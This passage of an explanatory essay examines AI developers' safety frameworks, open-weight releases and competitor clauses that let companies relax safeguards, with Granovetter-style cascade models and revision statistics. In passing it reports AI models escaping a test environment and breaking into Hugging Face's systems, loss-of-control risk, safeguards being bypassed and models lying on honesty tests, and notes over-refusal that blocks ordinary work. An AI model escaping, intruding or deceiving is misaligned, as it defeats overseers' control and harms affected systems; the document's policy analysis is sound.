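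Defenders already use open-weight models. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

Researchers benefit as well, because some work on how models function internally requires direct access to the weights.

A developer may take misuse seriously and still publish its model's weights because it considers concentrated power the greater danger. If a few companies control all access to advanced AI, they choose who can use it and at what price, and they can see what users type. A government that captured one of those companies would gain the same control. Published weights let other countries, universities and small firms study and build on frontier systems without permission.

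Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates models, says the argument from defence is overstated. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly. And while the developer of a closed model can fix it for all users at once, a fix to an open-weight model helps only those who install it.

Another reply is that defenders do need access but should get it before everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a developer's choice between releasing a model to everyone and giving defenders a head start. Across several successive models, the head start was the better choice in 80% to 95% of simulations. The highest figure was for the jump in attacking skill from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview.

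A head start works only if defenders use it quickly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives an example in which attackers find substitutes eight times as fast as defenders put protections in place. With a one-year head start, a defender then has only an 11% chance of being protected before an attacker has the capability, and a longer head start, even an endless one, would not raise that chance.

The same paper separates the case for open weights from the case for removing limits. It compares four policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start before publication in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in only 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions, and with wider ranges, controlled access almost tied for first place. Safeguards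 often help in the model even though experts can remove them, because they still deter casual misuse. The arguments from research and power likewise support access to the weights without requiring a developer to leave in every dangerous skill.

### Whether someone always will

In the formula, the probability of a release approaches 1 only as the number of independent developers grows without limit. Few companies can build a frontier model, and their willingness to publish can change.

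Four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept the secret until the late 1970s. Then the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Fear of a rival can also end restraint. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and resolved to tell nobody. He changed course when war broke out because he feared that Germany was building a bomb, though he later concluded that this fear had been exaggerated.

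For cyber skills, recent releases support a weaker version of the premise that somebody will publish every new capability as soon as it exists. Developers have released strong models with few effective limits, but some months after closed models had reached the same level. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks it was set, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers couldn't finish the cyber test. TechInformed reports that American and British government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot then published the model's weights.

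Moonshot, however, tried to limit its next model's ability to exploit software flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is a version of K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed this ability improving as the training continued. The company traced the improvement to security material in the training data and security exercises in a later stage of training, and removed both before the open release. It kept general coding tasks.

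Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model was given the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores, along with those of K3 and a rival open model.

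| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

An open-weight developer can evidently withhold a capability and still publish its model. Moonshot also chose a method that is harder to reverse than refusal training, since anyone who wants the missing skill has to teach it to the model. It did so within months of releasing K3, which suggests that a developer's caution can change. Z.ai changed in a similar direction. It had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but later in 2026 it helped write one for open-weight models generally.

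Removing the security material lowered the score by only 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57 points that the extra training had added. Even with this cut, the released model matched a closed model from June in AISI's tests. The before-and-after scores come from Moonshot's own test, and only Moonshot has the uncut version. Moonshot's motives are also hard to judge, because it was already under scrutiny after K3 escaped a test environment in August and under pressure from Washington over its use of American chips.

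Moonshot's stated rule is that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule allows an open model to become more dangerous whenever closed models do.

DeepSeek's score shows how little one developer's restraint can achieve alone. Without the cuts, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5%, the highest of the open models in the table. The cuts lowered its score by 9.5 points, but an attacker could instead use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored only 4.8 points below that 90.5%.

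## The argument that safeguards lose their point once a rival drops them

A company in Moonshot's position may start to wonder what its restraint achieves. Its reasoning might go like this:

1. A rival offers the same capability without the safeguard.
2. Anyone who wants to misuse the capability can go to the rival.
3. So the safeguard prevents no misuse.
4. The safeguard still costs the company money and customers.

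Therefore the company should drop it.

A responsible company could accept this argument. If a filter protects nobody, the company could do more good by spending the filter's budget on repairing vulnerable software.

But the third step doesn't follow from the second. People who could use the rival's model may not know about it or may find it hard to run. The argument also covers only deliberate misuse, so it isn't a reason to drop safeguards that protect ordinary users from bad advice or stop a model from doing damage by itself.

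### Absolute risk, marginal risk and baselines

Companies usually express this reasoning in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Absolute risk, the total risk that a model or the whole industry poses, is hard to estimate for catastrophes because they are rare and leave little data. Developers therefore often find it easier to ask what difference one model makes.

Whether safeguards still have a point after a rival drops them depends on the baseline used to judge risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, lists several baselines a developer can compare its model with: human performance on the same task, a world in which attackers have no AI, the models available at some past date, its own previous model, or a competitor's model.

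Suppose a company is considering whether to release a model without safeguards. The first unguarded model of that strength would raise the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack to 4%. A second would raise it only to 4.2%, because most attackers need just one.

| Baseline | Chance before the release | Chance after it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| Models available in 2023 | 1.5% | 4% | 2.5 points |
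| The company's previous model | 2.5% | 4% | 1.5 points |
| A rival's equally strong, unguarded model | 4% | 4.2% | 0.2 points |

The company's model is the same in every row. In the last row its marginal risk is lowest, although the absolute risk is highest.

The rival can make the same calculation with the first company's model as its baseline. Each company then takes responsibility for an increase of 0.2 points. Together their models have raised the chance by 2.7 points since 2023, so neither company takes responsibility for the remaining 2.3 points.

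Other industries also judge safety by comparison, but seldom with the worst performer. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They see a closer parallel in biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already study may add little risk. But those laboratories work under strict oversight, which frontier AI lacked when the brief appeared.

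### What the companies wrote into their policies

Since late 2023, developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they require before releasing or further developing a model. Thirteen organisations had one by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

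| Company | Version | How other developers' models enter the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 and May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may reduce security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
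| Meta | February 2025 | It rates a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools |

Amazon's wording is the least direct. Its example of an existing tool is internet search, and the brief says only that such tools might include other models.

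OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause. The clause covers biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities at two levels. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical capability opens a new route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It could lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has a system with a High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

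When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers to a rival releasing a high-risk system, but the framework itself can also apply when a rival has only developed one.

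OpenAI's internal safety advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's conditions, such as a public announcement, do not apply to this step.

Anthropic's clause was originally much narrower. In 2023 the company would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version let it loosen them when an ordinary competitor was close to a threshold, on the grounds that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic also promised to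 stay more conservative than the other developer. It replaced this policy in February 2026.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed its broadest clause, under which its adoption of the whole framework could depend on what other organisations did. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still allows comparisons with rivals. When the company judges whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider that similar public models have few protections, in which case it regards the added risk as "likely low". It may also accept security that only matches that of similar models, whereas OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to stay ahead of the rival.

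Meta has changed its test more substantially. Under the old one, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to be rated critical. If two companies each had a model able to help someone build the same weapon, neither model would be unique, so both could avoid that rating. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version, replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", a requirement both models could meet. Meta still tests a group of comparable models, including other companies', and uses the results to anticipate risks and choose safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had evaluated its Muse Spark model under the updated framework.

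OpenAI's clause was still in force on 1 September 2026, when the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability under the same framework. Axios had reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last much longer. OpenAI's separate policy for complying with Californian and European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no competitor clause. When OpenAI (2026) published that policy in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

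Neither the GovAI brief nor OpenAI's later account of its safeguards, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), records a company using such a clause. The OpenAI account instead describes the company tightening its safeguards. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. A rival's carelessness would not have justified skipping these measures, because the danger came from OpenAI's own model.

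### What a company must know before it follows

To use a competitor clause properly, a company has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and how total risk would change if the company relaxed its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that the frameworks don't explain how companies would make any of these judgments.

Companies struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have access only to published results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Companies have sometimes tested one another's models, which can help.

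OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what its own model can do, so its mistakes should tend towards too much protection. Treating a rival's test results the same way could have the opposite effect, because OpenAI might decide too early that the rival had caught up and remove protection that was still useful.

The rival's safeguards are harder still to assess. A company may keep some secret for commercial or security reasons, and outsiders can't always tell from a model's behavior what measures the company took before release. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different methods. A developer that misses this will underestimate the rival's safeguards and cut its own too far.

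Companies also lack a clear measure of how good their safeguards are. OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody can tell how much assurance would be enough.

Outsiders can judge an open-weight model much more reliably, because they can test it directly. SaferAI and AISI tested the Chinese models this way and found few effective limits. A company therefore has better evidence for relaxing its safeguards when the rival's model is open-weight than when it is closed.

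The remaining judgement is whether total risk would increase, and OpenAI gives no figure for what would count as a "meaningful" increase. Commercial pressure also biases all these judgements towards dropping safeguards, since a company saves money by concluding that its rival is strong and careless and that following it would do no harm.

### Which harms grow when a second company follows

Williams and colleagues argue that following a rival in dropping safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if three conditions hold. Attackers must know about the rival's unguarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The brief calls the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

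When a second company drops the safeguards on an equally capable model, attackers who already run the rival's model gain little, but others may gain a lot. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a capability, and 80 of them know about the rival's open-weight model and have the hardware to run it. The other 20 use only a well-known chatbot. If the chatbot's maker drops its safeguards, the number of people able to misuse the capability rises from 80 to 100.

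Even the skilled attacker may benefit from access to both models if they have different strengths. For example, the rival's model might be able to carry out only the first two stages of a three-stage attack, and the company's model only the last two. Neither model could complete the attack alone, but an attacker with unguarded access to both could, even if the models' overall scores were equal.

Many harms involve no attacker. A chatbot may give dangerous health advice, worsen a user's delusions or assist a suicide attempt, and such harms grow with the number of people who use it. If a company with 5% of the market drops the relevant safeguard, 5% of the market is exposed. If a company with 40% then follows, the exposed share rises to 45%, nine times as high, even though the larger company only copied its small rival.

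A rule that a developer must stay safer than its rival, like the one in OpenAI's clause, would not by itself prevent this. If the larger company kept safeguards that stopped half the harm, exposure would still rise to 25 units.

A model that might escape human control is dangerous whatever other models exist. If one poorly guarded model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, provided their failures are independent. Models built in similar ways may fail in the same circumstances, which would lower the combined figure. Escaped models that exchanged code or strategies could increase the danger.

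| Harm | Only the rival is unguarded | The company follows |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by one attacker who already has the rival's model | 1 equipped attacker | 1 equipped attacker |
| Misuse by a varied group of 100 | 80 equipped attackers | 100 equipped attackers |
| Accidental harm to users | 5 units of exposure | 45 units of exposure |
| Loss of control | 1% | 1.99% |

Google DeepMind's policy partly reflects these differences. It lists rivals' protections as a consideration when people could misuse a model, but not when the company is choosing deployment safeguards for a model that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's clause has no such exception and covers AI self-improvement, where a rival's weak safeguards do little to make OpenAI's own less useful.

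### How a moving baseline wears safeguards down

Even if every company judged its marginal risk correctly, total risk could keep growing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to slowly heating water that a frog doesn't notice.

Suppose developers accept any change that raises total risk by no more than 5% above its current level. Five developers each make two changes a year, and each change raises risk by the full 5%. If total risk starts at 100, it reaches about 163 after one year (100 × 1.05¹⁰) and 265 after two. Every change is within the limit because it is measured against a baseline that earlier changes have raised. A developer could also get around the limit by splitting a 15% increase into three steps.

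The baseline can also jump when one careless developer releases a dangerous model, and other companies may then lower their safeguards in quick succession.

One proposed fix is to measure risk against a fixed baseline, such as the level in 2023. If the limit in the example stayed at 105, the second change would exceed it, since the total would rise to about 110.

Companies already use fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI asks whether a model would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used a 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before taking safeguards into account. Both companies applied their competitor clauses later, when deciding how much protection a dangerous model needed. A company could therefore classify its model as dangerous and still conclude that protecting it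 was less worthwhile because of a rival's release.

A fixed baseline also needs a rule about whose risk counts. If the rule limits the industry's total risk, one careless developer can use up the whole allowance before more cautious ones release. If it limits only what each developer adds, twenty developers could add 5 units each and double the total from 100 to 200.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a compromise in which developers commit to being at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would keep any one company from falling below the rest, but the baseline could still fall if they all weakened their safeguards together.

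### The companies' reply

The Forum's report gives its member companies' case against a fixed standard. A company that kept to one could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and might be unable to maintain it without industry-wide or international rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a baseline from 2023 gradually becomes outdated.

The market-share example can also support the companies. If the company with 40% of the market keeps a safeguard that annoys its users, and a quarter of them move to the unguarded rival, exposure rises from 5 units to 15. If the company instead loosens the safeguard enough to keep those users, and lets through a tenth of the harm, exposure rises only to 5 + 4 = 9. Loosening the safeguard protects more people than keeping it intact whenever the share of harm the company lets through is smaller than the share of users it would otherwise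 lose to the rival.

A company that relied on this argument would need evidence that users were leaving because of the safeguard. Users might plausibly leave a model that keeps refusing ordinary work. They are much less likely to leave over a filter on questions about biological weapons, because most customers never encounter it.

OpenAI could add that its clause is narrower than the argument its critics attack. The clause covers only a few severe dangers, so it doesn't permit OpenAI to weaken protection for people seeking health advice, and it rules out any change that would meaningfully increase overall risk. If applied perfectly, it would let OpenAI weaken safeguards only when doing so did little harm. But the people who apply it all work for or oversee OpenAI. The safety advisory group recommends a course of action, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee supervises them.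 OpenAI promises to share supporting information that outsiders could check, but it doesn't promise to do so before the change takes effect.

Lowering safeguards may also benefit a company less than it expects. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and that courts may reject the claim that one company's conduct made no difference. They give the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold every owner liable. An AI company would also find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a harm if it had once guarded against it, then removed the safeguard because a rival had none.

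## How one company's retreat can set off others

When a company drops a safeguard because one rival lacks it, the next company faces two rivals without it. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of chain reactions like this, with riots as the main example. A few people will throw a stone when nobody else has, while others join in only once a crowd has formed.

### Thresholds

In Granovetter's model, each party has a threshold, which is the number of others that must act before it does. For AI developers, acting would mean dropping a limit such as a filter or a promised delay. The two groups below differ only in developer B's threshold.

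| Developer | Threshold in the first group | Threshold in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 |
| F | 5 | 5 |
| **Developers that end up dropping the limit** | **6** | **1** |

In the first group, A drops the limit without waiting for anyone. B follows after one retreat, C after two, and so on until all six have dropped it. In the second group, A still drops it first, but B now waits for a second retreat, and no other company drops the limit.

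More generally, let *N*(*k*) be the number of developers with a threshold of *k* or lower. Once *k* developers have dropped the limit, *N*(*k*) will have dropped it by the next step, and the process stops when *N*(*k*) = *k*. In the first group, *N*(0) = 1, *N*(1) = 2, *N*(2) = 3 and so on, so the process continues until six developers have dropped the limit. In the second group, *N*(1) = 1, so it stops after one.

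The average threshold is 2.5 in the first group and about 2.7 in the second. Two industries that are almost equally cautious can therefore end up with six careless developers or with one. Anyone who saw only the outcome would probably think the second group had much stronger principles than it does. The second group's restraint is also fragile. If F, the most cautious developer, drops the limit for an unrelated reason, such as a change of chief executive, the number of developers without the limit rises to two. B and C then drop it too, followed by D and E.

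This simple version counts every retreat equally, which is unrealistic when some companies set the example for the rest. If A's retreat counted as two because the others model their policies on A's, the second group would unravel as well.

### What sets a developer's threshold

Suppose a filter is worth $10 million a year to a company in staff loyalty and reputation, but each rival without a filter takes $4 million a year of the company's sales. With two such rivals, the company loses $8 million and keeps the filter. With three, it loses $12 million and drops it, so its threshold is three. A $5 million penalty for dropping the filter would raise the threshold to four.

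Staff can raise or lower the threshold. Some join a company because of its limits and may leave if it abandons those limits, while others want to work on the most capable models and may leave if the company slows down. The marginal-risk argument lowers the threshold even for a company that isn't losing customers, because each rival's retreat makes the company's own contribution to the danger look smaller.

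A law could make a developer keep a limit even if its rivals dropped theirs, but only if the law itself set the limit. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but what counts as a violation is still unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A developer can also rewrite its framework, but must then publish the new text and a justification within 30 days (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*).

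### Anthropic's pause commitment and what replaced it

The best-known retreat so far is Anthropic's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of this kind. It matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet protect them.

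Anthropic had begun to soften that promise before 2026. Zhu compared the versions and found that by October 2024, if Anthropic could not put a required safeguard in place at once, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Some firm rules remained until early 2026. Anthropic would pause training a model if it lacked the security the model needed, and as a last resort would delete the weights of a model it could not secure. But the policy also contained the escape clause about competitors, which could release Anthropic from even these rules.

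Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, including filters on requests and answers, even if its rivals did not do the same. Security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model's weights became a recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

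Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of publication. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, it describes the dangers of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it lists public, non-binding goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to develop an in-house method for getting past its own filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of paid outsiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A company can evidently make progress under non-binding goals, though Anthropic chose this goal and judged the result itself.

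### A retreat made in advance

Anthropic gave a collective-action problem as its main reason. It argued that the total danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on with weak protection, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. But Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" and that it was preparing for it because it was likely.

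In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic acted on the number of retreats it expected, since it did not claim that its threshold had been reached. Expectations can start a chain of retreats that the thresholds alone would not. If six developers have thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, none of them will move first, and the limit holds. But if one of the two developers with a threshold of 1 becomes convinced, rightly or wrongly, that somebody else is about to drop the limit, it drops the limit itself. The other developer with that threshold then has a real retreat to respond to, and once it has followed, the remaining four do so in turn.

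Rivals were only part of the explanation, though. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) said that its capability thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But even an extensive laboratory trial had not established that the risk was high. With such evidence, it could hardly persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. The research organisation RAND had also judged that some of the strictest security the old policy seemed to demand was not currently possible for anyone.

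Even a company with no competitors would have faced the vague thresholds and the impossible security requirements. Version 3.0 is therefore a weaker example of competitive pressure than the collective-action passage suggests on its own.

### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix on competitors retains some of Anthropic's promises to delay, mainly for "highly capable" models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly helps double the pace of AI progress.

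| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay until it has one or loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
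| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay covers the case that worries people most, in which several developers have highly capable models and one of them is careless. The second promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence of every competitor's safeguards, so one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from it. A careful but secretive rival can have the same effect, because Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

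Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this reverses the old arrangement. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic had perfect information about its rivals, the two arrangements might often lead to the same conduct. But when the evidence is unclear, Anthropic stays with the safeguards it started from, which are now weaker.

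Anthropic has added some protection against abuse of the marginal-risk argument. If it considers the industry's total risk high and goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules make a retreat slower and more visible but don't forbid it.

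A revision in April 2026 made clear that Anthropic might also pause in cases the appendix does not cover. In version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

### Criticism, and Karnofsky's defence

Williams and Freund of GovAI thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, deploying such a model would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger because it is expensive. A report in which the company calls the risk too high and then explains why it is going ahead will not have the same effect.

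They also reported a loss of trust. Many people had taken the commitment to be binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Since other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, some might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding any new reporting.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, answers that the strict rules had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. Staff had a reason to find that a model had not crossed a threshold if declaring that it had would trigger requirements the company could not meet. He also thinks that a company which paused alone in the political climate of early 2026 would have looked alarmist, and that some developers just behind the frontier would have treated the pause as an opportunity. He does not rule out a future pause, but doubts that anyone can specify in advance when pausing alone would be wise.

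The point about opportunity goes beyond Granovetter's model, in which one party's restraint never makes another less restrained. If a rival speeds up because the leader has slowed down, a pause by one company improves safety less than the model implies. Even so, Karnofsky describes a reason to time a pause carefully, and Anthropic has since chosen a time to slow down. Nine months after version 3.0, it delayed its next training run, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. By then the heads of rival companies had publicly endorsed slower development, so the risk of looking alarmist had fallen.

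Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and later paused anyway, but without the promise, outsiders could no longer predict or demand that conduct. After weighing this, Williams and Freund took a more positive view than they had at first. Anthropic had lowered none of its existing protections, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They were less persuaded by Karnofsky's remark that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". They argued that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should press for it harder than Anthropic had.

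### Whether other developers followed

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and recorded whether each substantive change between versions strengthened, weakened or removed a commitment, or moved it to another document. Of the 306 changes, 75% weakened, removed or moved a commitment. These figures exclude the 173 new commitments.

The table gives the revisions in order of date, leaving out one by xAI that contained a single traced change.

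| Developer | Date of new version | Changes traced | Share that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | 57 | 82% |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 32 | 94% |
| xAI | August 2025 | 27 | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 23 | 74% |
| xAI | December 2025 | 4 | 25% |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 13 | 69% |
| **Anthropic (version 3.0)** | **February 2026** | **60** | **93%** |
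| Meta | April 2026 | 24 | 46% |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | 16 | 38% |
| xAI | June 2026 | 34 | 71% |
| Naver | July 2026 | 15 | 73% |

The rows below version 3.0 look somewhat better than those above it, which is not what we would expect if it had set off a wave of retreats. Excluding Anthropic's own revisions, about three quarters of the changes before version 3.0 were weakenings, compared with 58% (52 of 89) afterwards. OpenAI had still not replaced its April 2025 framework as of September 2026.

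These percentages can mislead because they treat every change as equally important. Meta's revision strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones. But Meta had also promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level, and it now allows release if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate". That change could matter more than a dozen improvements in record-keeping. xAI had required its models to lie in fewer than half of the cases on a particular honesty test, and in June it replaced that number with a general statement that risks must be acceptable.

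The coding has weaknesses too. Zhu counted commitments that became both stronger and weaker as weakened. Without those mixed cases, the overall share falls from 75% to 70%. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the independent checks on it, so a product of one of the companies under study helped to assess all of them. No second person coded the changes independently. On a sample of fifty commitments, two other Claude models classed 77% and 78% of the changes as weakenings, compared with 85% in the final coding. The direction of the result holds, but the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

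### Imitation and parallel change

Companies can change in the same direction because they face the same pressures, so even if several had clearly weakened their policies after version 3.0, that would not have proved that any of them were following Anthropic. Showing imitation would require evidence that a later company copied something specific from an earlier one or cited it as a reason.

In the explanations Zhu quotes, no company cites Anthropic's change, and xAI published no explanations. The competitor clauses are a more plausible case of copying, since OpenAI introduced one in April 2025, six months after Anthropic broadened its own. Regulation, rather than a competitor, may have given Microsoft a reason to do less than it had promised voluntarily. In February 2026, it changed its promised discussion of its framework from every six months to every twelve, saying that it was aligning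 the schedule with its regulatory obligations. The European Union's code of practice requires a review at least once a year.

Companies may also drift away from restraint without reacting to their rivals. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 when seals in its booster rockets failed. Engineers had seen erosion in those seals on earlier flights. Each flight that survived made the damage seem more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. The people involved believed that the launch was safe.

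An AI company could follow the same path alone. It releases a model after a shortened test, nothing goes wrong, and the shorter test becomes normal. If five companies do this under similar deadlines, their policies will weaken at the same time, and an outsider may mistake this for a cascade. A pact between rivals would help against a true cascade but would do less against this kind of drift. For drift, Barkett and colleagues instead recommend safety teams that product managers cannot overrule and outside evaluators who do not depend on the companies for money or access.

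The timing fits drift or shared pressure better than a chain that began with version 3.0. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already weakened most of the commitments they changed, and Stelling and colleagues had warned that some commitments were weakening without clear justification. All these revisions could still be part of a slower chain that started with Anthropic's in October 2024.

A company can respond to a rival's retreat only if it notices. Zhu found that readers who relied on a company's own account of a revision would miss, or learn only vaguely of, 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Competitors probably read the full texts anyway. Customers, employees and journalists, who might penalize a company for retreating, are less likely to. A quiet retreat may therefore do less harm to the company that makes it, while an open one such as Anthropic's gives rivals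 a better excuse to retreat too but also exposes the company to criticism.

### Restricted models and military contracts

Changes in written policy are only indirect evidence of how developers behave. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 provides more direct evidence, because rivals soon had models with similar cyberattack skills. In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 with safeguards that testers easily bypassed. If the simplest version of the cascade argument were right, other developers should then have become less willing to restrict such capabilities.

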